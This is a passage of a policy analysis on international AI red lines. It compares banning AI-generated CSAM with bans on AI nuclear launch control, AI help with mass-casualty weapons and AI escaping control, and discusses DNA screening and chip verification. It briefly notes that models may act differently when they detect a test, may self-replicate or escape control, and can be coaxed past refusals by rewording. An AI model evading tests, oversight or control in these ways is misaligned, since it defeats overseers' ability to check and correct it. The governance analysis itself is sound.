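| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Some, and the EU itself | Understanding the risks |
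| Paris summit declaration, 2025 | No | Yes | Many, and the EU itself | Open and ethical AI |
| G7 text on minors, June 2026 | Yes | Not in the G7 | France, Germany, Italy | Child safety |
| Children's coalition, July 2026 | No | No | Ten | Child safety |
| Shanghai organisation, July 2026 | No | Yes | None reported | Development and cooperation |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | No | No | Finland, France, the Netherlands | Testing and reporting |
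| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not involved | Human control of military AI |

### Two declarations in Paris

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

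The signatories promised common methods for evaluating models, faster sharing of information about serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They acknowledged the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models but did not say what they would do about it. The declaration contains no bans. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, which helps to run the red lines campaign, said the declaration lacked teeth.

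The next day, dozens of countries signed a declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Child safety therefore attracted several times as many governments as the safety of advanced models, in the same city and with the same host. This supports the view that child safety is the easier subject to begin with, but companies and governments may find it easier because it requires less of them.

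The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus* (2026), a companion charter for companies and governments, has five parts, three of which cover independent research and how to organise and publish it. OpenAI signed it and promised $2 million for the research. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, researchers will control their own conclusions and publish negative results. These safeguards are useful, but paying for research is a much smaller commitment than proving a system safe before any child can reach it, which Guterres demands of companies.

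Of the 18 members of the children's coalition, only Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands have signed the wider declaration. The other 14 include Spain and Kenya, which launched the coalition with France. Five of the declaration's nine signatories were not coalition members. This is weak evidence that child safety is not leading governments on to harder subjects, since four months is a short time and France may not have invited all the coalition's members to sign.

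Companies have continued to make their own promises. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to ten principles for responsible development. A British foundation drafted the principles, which are also voluntary, after a meeting with King Charles III.

### A treaty that would begin with illegal content

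The most direct proposal to start from prohibited content comes from five academics, Cleenewerck de Kiev, Graydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Urgent Need for a Global Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that national laws and voluntary promises cannot stop AI-generated CSAM and intimate images made without consent, because offenders can move models and websites across borders within hours. They want a binding treaty with these main parts:

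- All members would treat AI-generated CSAM as a serious crime, even when the child shown does not exist.
- A person's face, voice and other physical traits would become a form of intellectual property that others could use only with consent.
- Developers of generative models above a set level of capability would have to build in safeguards, keep logs, mark their output and accept regular independent assessments.
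- An international body, perhaps run jointly by the UN's crime office and INTERPOL, would take anonymous reports about illegal content and about companies whose safeguards fail.
- Richer members would pay for detection tools and police training in poorer ones.

Two of these ideas would fill gaps. Neither the Budapest Convention nor the UN cybercrime convention puts duties on careless developers, and the money for poorer members is close to what developing countries asked for in Geneva. The reporting body could also be useful beyond CSAM because it would accept evidence that a model's filters do not work, and that evidence could concern a model that helps people attack computer networks.

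The proposal's greatest weakness is that it ties a ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which governments agree on, to subjects they dispute. They disagree about who owns a likeness, and the United States and China are unlikely to accept the treaty's requirement that privacy standards for biometric data be at least as strict as the EU's. Ownership of a likeness is also a poor way to describe the crime. CSAM would be wrong even with a licence to use the child's face, which no child could validly grant, and a wholly invented child has no likeness to own.

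Even the CSAM part of the proposal by Cleenewerck de Kiev and colleagues is disputed, since the UN cybercrime convention lets states leave out images of children who do not exist. They offer no such option and do not explain how Japan or the United States could join. A treaty that covered only images of real children, including altered ones, would start from much firmer agreement.

A threshold designed for the most capable models might also exempt the small open image generators that run on a home computer and that offenders often adapt. A lower threshold would cover these generators, but developers still could not monitor downloaded copies.

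An anonymous channel may help researchers and employees who fear being sued. For ordinary reports of illegal images, it would partly duplicate the existing hotlines and send more leads to police forces that cannot investigate the ones they have. The proposal would fund training and tools, but it includes no estimate of how many analysts the new body would need.

The five academics answer the objection that a treaty would limit national sovereignty by saying that members would keep discretion over implementation, including "enforcement intensity". A government could therefore join, pass the required laws and do very little to enforce them. The academics concede that enforcement would be challenging and cite the Budapest Convention and the chemical weapons treaty as precedents. But the chemical weapons treaty relies on international inspectors who visit factories, and their proposal gives no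 international body a right to inspect a developer. The proposal also has no procedure for adding other dangers later, so even a successful treaty would cover only images and likenesses unless its members negotiated again.

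## Which AI dangers could be banned in the same way

CSAM has five features that made a nearly universal ban possible. One sentence can define its core, an analyst can recognise the finished file, and the child in the picture is a visible victim. No government or lawful company wants to keep it, and outsiders can check whether a website hosts it. Other AI dangers share only some of these features, and each missing feature would make a ban harder.

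Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other specialists proposed a shorter test in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, under which a red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. The test doesn't consider who would lose from a ban or who could check compliance, issues that have held up a treaty on autonomous weapons and a full ban on nuclear tests.

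| | AI-generated CSAM | AI control of nuclear launch | AI help with mass-casualty weapons | AI that escapes human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can one sentence define it? | Yes for real children; disputed for invented ones | Yes for the launch decision; no for "human control" | Partly; it depends on the user | No agreed threshold |
| Is there a finished item to recognise? | Yes, the image | No | Rarely; a dangerous DNA sequence is one | No |
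| Is there a visible victim? | Yes, if the child is real | No | Not before an attack | No |
| Does any state or company want to keep the ability? | Not the images, but companies want general image generators | Not the launch decision, but armed forces want AI close to it | Some states may; companies want models that are good at biology | Not escape, but companies and states want autonomous AI |
| Can others check? | Yes for images; partly for models | Hardly at all | Partly, by testing models that a company hosts | Only indirectly, through chips |

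### AI-generated CSAM

Governments agree to ban sexual images made by altering pictures of real children, but not those of children who do not exist, so the definition and the victim are both clear only when the child is real. These images are as easy to recognise as other child sexual abuse material, though analysts increasingly struggle to tell whether AI made them.

No law-abiding person wants child sexual abuse images, but every maker of image generators wants a model that draws people well, and much the same skill produces the illegal images. Hotlines can check websites, and regulators can test generators that companies run on their own servers if the law allows it, but nobody can check the copies of open-weight models on private computers.

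Campaigners increasingly want to ban AI systems' ability to generate CSAM as well as the images themselves. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. The version that gained support there would prohibit the public release of advanced AI systems that can generate CSAM at all. The EU's rule is weaker because it accepts systems with reasonable and adequate safeguards.

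### AI control of a nuclear launch

"No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" is as short and clear as anything in CSAM law, but the human who must decide instead may simply approve what an AI recommends. Suppose a president has six minutes to decide, and a system that has read the radar data recommends launching. If the president follows the advice without time to question it, the human decision is only a formality. The experts in London called this "rubber-stamping" and expected that it would always be difficult to detect.

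A ban on letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons would be harder to check than a ban on online content, because the evidence would be software and procedures inside a secret command system. There is also no victim yet. No government is known to want to hand over this decision, although a state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might see some use in automatic retaliation. Armed forces do want AI that detects attacks sooner and proposes responses, which the 2024 American and Chinese statement did not address.

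Outsiders can hardly check any of this, because no nuclear power will open its command system to a rival. Compliance depends instead on each side's fear of an accident in its own forces, which may be enough. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, even though the weapons were central to their rivalry.

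### Help with mass-casualty weapons

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by a group of Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

The word "substantially" makes this red line hard to apply. Russell and the other specialists at the World Economic Forum concede that the line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. An explanation of how a virus spreads between people is ordinary teaching for a medical student, adds nothing for an expert, and could conceivably help someone planning an attack. An analyst who saw only the text could not tell these cases apart, whereas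 an analyst can recognize an abuse image without knowing anything about the person who requested it.

There would be victims only after an attack, and none if the ban succeeded. The ban has an advantage over the other two new candidates because treaties already outlaw biological and chemical weapons. Several of the London experts therefore preferred to extend those treaties to AI through court rulings and interpretation, as the European committees did with CSAM, rather than negotiate a new and possibly weaker text.

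However, US intelligence agencies have begun to state that some offensive biological programmes are active, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Companies have a lawful reason to want models that are good at biology, since the same knowledge helps to develop drugs and vaccines. Regulators can test those models where a company hosts them, with the limits described below.

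### Systems that escape human control

The IDAIS version would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule is less exact than it sounds, because AI already does part of the work of building new AI with general human approval. The experts in London accepted that any threshold is therefore partly arbitrary.

Leading AI companies define self-improvement thresholds differently. In 2025, OpenAI's included a model that brought about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. Anthropic's was a model that could achieve roughly two years of past growth in effective computing power in one year. Both thresholds are measurable, but a company could cross one without crossing the other, and both measure the speed of research rather than whether people have lost control of AI.

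If AI systems were banned from copying themselves to places they should not be, there would be no item to recognise until a system had already done so, and by then the ban would have failed. There is also no identifiable victim, although the people who fear this danger most think everyone could be a victim. No company wants its system to escape, but companies and governments do want systems that work for days without supervision, and each increase in independence makes them more useful and harder to supervise.

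A duty to shut down a system that is no longer under human control is easier to write as a rule. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) traces this duty to the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which Rotenberg's organisation promotes. It requires a specific action from the operator, much as the law requires a host to delete a file, but it works only while the operator can still switch the system off.

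### Banning an item and banning an ability

A content ban applies to existing items. An analyst finds a file, compares it with a definition and removes it. The file does not change between inspections, so a second analyst can repeat the judgement, and a mistake affects only that file.

A ban on a capability covers what a system might do, so inspectors have nothing to examine until someone gets the system to do it. A model can refuse a request but answer a reworded version. It can also gain abilities after an inspection, when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools. A mistake in judging a model affects all its users, either by leaving them with a dangerous tool or by taking away a useful one.

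The law therefore has to act after the fact in some cases and in advance in others. According to the World Economic Forum piece, governments will probably punish people after they misuse AI, as with other crimes, but set design requirements in advance for what AI systems must not do. Someone who downloads CSAM has committed a crime that a court can examine, whereas a developer whose model could help start an epidemic may not have harmed anyone, and waiting for evidence of harm would defeat the purpose of the requirements.

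Regulators ban some products for the harm they might cause. Randolph and Rotenberg give the example of lawn darts, heavy pointed darts for a garden game, which a US agency banned in 1988 after a few deaths. But unlike AI systems, lawn darts are all dangerous in the same way, and the agency could cite actual deaths, while an AI regulator would often have only test results.

### DNA screening, the nearest thing to a hash list

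One control on biological weapons does check individual items, in this case laboratories' orders for custom-made DNA. Many of the companies that build DNA from digital sequences compare each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they check who the customer is before filling it.

Nucleic acid screening began much as the fight against CSAM did, with private groups acting before governments. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies developed screening software for voluntary use after scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, and that the US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. But companies compiled their lists of sequences to screen for separately. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*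 warns that an order one company refused might therefore pass at another. Hash lists reduced the same problem for abuse images by letting companies share what analysts had found.

The United States moved towards a single list of dangerous DNA sequences on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, which requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, will keep the list and test the screening software. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block jobs that approved software has not cleared. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy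 takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main gap is that it covers only federally funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Scientists quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report of an article in *Science*, were mostly favourable but cautious. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that the policy would make misuse harder, and hoped that it would push companies to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only within the United States and does nothing about machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money.

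Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. That is about one in ten, compared with the target of more than 80 percent by 2030 that Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, since the largest suppliers screen theirs. But having a screening system does not guarantee that it works well. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders from a fictitious organisation that should have worried them.

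They also describe a free-rider problem, because a supplier that skips the checks can sell faster and more cheaply. A law would remove that advantage, which helps to explain why the industry has asked for one. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives commit themselves to little by signing, since the duty falls on another industry.

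Governments may not need a treaty to spread the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of purchases, and that American rules could reach roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. The EU is considering a binding law with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue, and Britain has voluntary guidance. China has no national policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry's screening consortium.

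The comparison with hash lists has two limits. A picture on a hash list is illegal for almost everyone, but a vaccine laboratory may need a sequence on the DNA list. A match therefore leads to an enquiry about the customer instead of a deletion, and somebody has to pay for that enquiry. The DNA lists also contain known dangers, as hash lists contain known images, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI design tools could quickly make rules that depend on lists obsolete. Google DeepMind has built an early version of a watermark for AI-designed proteins, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A watermark helps only if the maker of the design tool has added one.

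Openness also has different effects in DNA screening. Naming the companies that sent poor reports seems to have improved reporting of CSAM, but naming careless DNA suppliers would give attackers a list of places to try. Monrad and his colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

Screening DNA orders is still the best model for dealing with AI help with biological weapons, because it applies when someone has to turn advice into physical material and so avoids the hard question of what advice counts as dangerous. It does not address AI control of nuclear launches or AI systems that escape control, because neither involves a supplier who could screen orders.

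### Testing what a model can do

When a danger doesn't involve a specific item that can be banned, regulators have to test the model. One method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task alone and with an AI system's help, and sometimes also how well the AI does it alone. To study weapons risks, researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

If 5 percent of beginners complete such a task without AI, then by the usual statistical standards researchers need about 50 people in each group to show reliably that a model raises the rate to 25 percent, and more than 400 to show a rise to 10 percent. Someone must also decide which of these increases is "substantial". By comparison, a hotline analyst can often judge an image in minutes.

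Tests of safeguards are cheaper but cannot prove that a model is safe. If 3,000 randomly chosen attempts to get forbidden help all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. For 100,000 real attempts, that could mean up to about 100 successes. Real attackers also repeat whatever works instead of choosing their attempts at random.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes further problems for a government that tests a rival's model. The government must confirm that it is testing the model the rival actually uses, and both sides must keep their secrets during the test. Secure areas on chips could help with both, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Even if these problems were solved, Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation may be too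 immature to show many of the properties that matter.

Systems that might escape control are the hardest to test, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. The experts in London said that researchers have already observed this in advanced systems. A photograph, by contrast, shows the same thing whether or not an analyst is examining it. The IDAIS scientists would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. This is a sensible default when evidence is scarce, but if no developer can yet do so, the requirement would in effect halt development of these systems.

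### Checking that other countries comply

Most research on verification therefore looks at something easier to count than abilities, namely the chips that train and run large models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months:

- security features built into the chips;
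- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The three methods that rely on people are available almost immediately, but how well they work depends on how many insiders are loyal to a cheating government. The three technical methods could provide stronger evidence, but a state could probably get around them until engineers have done much more work.

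Checking for a forbidden training run resembles an audit of chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a forbidden run needs 2 million, the operator must account for at least 5.2 million, or 72 percent, to show that it did not do one. If better methods halve what the run needs, the figure rises to 86 percent. Four data centres that each left half a million hours unexplained could together do the 2-million-hour run, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country.

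On-site inspection is the simplest tool and the one the proposals agree on most. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include it, whereas only four include checks built into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspections are possible now, but are laborious and cannot monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the technical tools would take years of research, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These views are compatible, since hardly anyone has yet made that effort. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes one attempt by the hardware firm Amodo, which is building a pilot system to repeat parts of a declared computation and compare the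 results.

Even if the tools worked, two gaps would remain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on monitored chips cannot detect research in secret data centres. Baker and colleagues stress that proving compliance with a technical rule, such as a cap on computing power, does not show that the rule prevents the danger it was written for. For example, a model that complies with the cap might still help to make a weapon.

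None of these tools would help enforce a ban on AI-generated CSAM, because a home computer can run an image generator. They are best suited to the worst-rated danger in the table, systems that escape control, because the companies most likely to build such systems need enormous numbers of chips. An agreement on CSAM would therefore give governments little practice in the inspections that a wider agreement would need.

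### The case for starting narrow

Supporters of a narrow start argue first that it is achievable. According to The Future Society, the experts in London broadly agreed that working step by step through existing coalitions and laws was more realistic than waiting for an ambitious treaty. Xinhua reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also proposed narrow agreements at the Security Council meeting of September 2026, though his example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", an approach Sheehan describes as modest and pragmatic. The two governments would work alongside each other without first having to trust each other.

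Narrow subjects also give rivals a reason to talk. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and found at least moderate agreement on every main category of AI risk except privacy. The weaker agreement on privacy matters for any ban that depends on reading people's messages. Talks also need the right officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes the stalling of the 2024 Geneva meeting to a mismatch between political and technical officials. Working on a narrow subject would let both governments find and correct such problems while little is at stake.

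Narrow rules may also produce tools that governments can reuse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checking whether exported chips are where they should be would be useful immediately and would test methods for wider AI agreements. The equivalent for CSAM is the duty the EU's safeguards rule puts on providers. A legislature could replace "abuse images" with "instructions for a biological weapon" and keep most of the rule's structure.

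The borrowed rule would need a far stricter standard, however. A generator that produces one illegal image in ten million requests might count as well protected, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Lawmakers could reuse the form of the rule, but they would still have to negotiate an acceptable failure rate.

### The case against

The sharpest opposition comes from people who think there is no time for a narrow start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes nearly the reverse. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people kept the AI applications they already have. If superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, as the paper's researchers at the Machine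 Intelligence Research Institute fear, years of diplomacy on easier subjects would use up political effort and give governments an excuse to put off the hard one.

Neither government has shown any willingness to accept such a halt, so the choice may be between a small agreement and none. Police, interior ministries and media regulators also do most child-safety work, and they would not otherwise be negotiating limits on AI training. But leaders can attend to fewer subjects than their officials can. At Evian the G7 leaders took up child safety and did not mention their own process for advanced AI, which is consistent with the fear that an easy subject crowds out a hard one.

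Other critics fear censorship. The London experts warned that broad bans on AI involving children could restrict access to information and freedom of expression. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, proposes different red lines, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. On this view, starting with forbidden content risks strengthening the governments whose own use of AI most needs limits. China wanted the UN cybercrime convention to cover false information, which shows that the risk is real.

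Supporters can answer that a ban would be hard to expand if it covered only images of real children, used a closed list and gave no power to search private messages. The rival list also does badly on the fourth row of the table, because some governments already use mass surveillance and want to keep it. Global Partners Digital replies that its red lines only apply human-rights law that already binds states. This is a good legal argument, but governments that ignore the existing law are unlikely to accept inspectors to enforce it.

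The hardest objection to answer is that a narrow ban does not affect states' main interests. States comply easily with bans on things they do not want, and such bans have widened mainly when the agreement included voting rules, money or penalties. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the new talks between the United States and China will take place while the two countries compete over chips, military uses and commercial leadership, so any discussion of safety will be open to suspicion about motives and access. Agreeing that CSAM is wrong would not reduce that suspicion, because neither side doubts that the other opposes it.

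Russell and the other specialists want a red line to be hard enough to comply with that developers have to improve their methods, not just add a filter to a system's output. A ban on AI-generated CSAM that punished only users would be too weak by this standard. A stronger ban would require developers to clean their training data, test their models before release and show the results to an outside body. It would also give regulators practice with duties that matter for weapons and loss of control. Companies that would have to pay for it would resist it more strongly, as would governments that want their own developers to move quickly.
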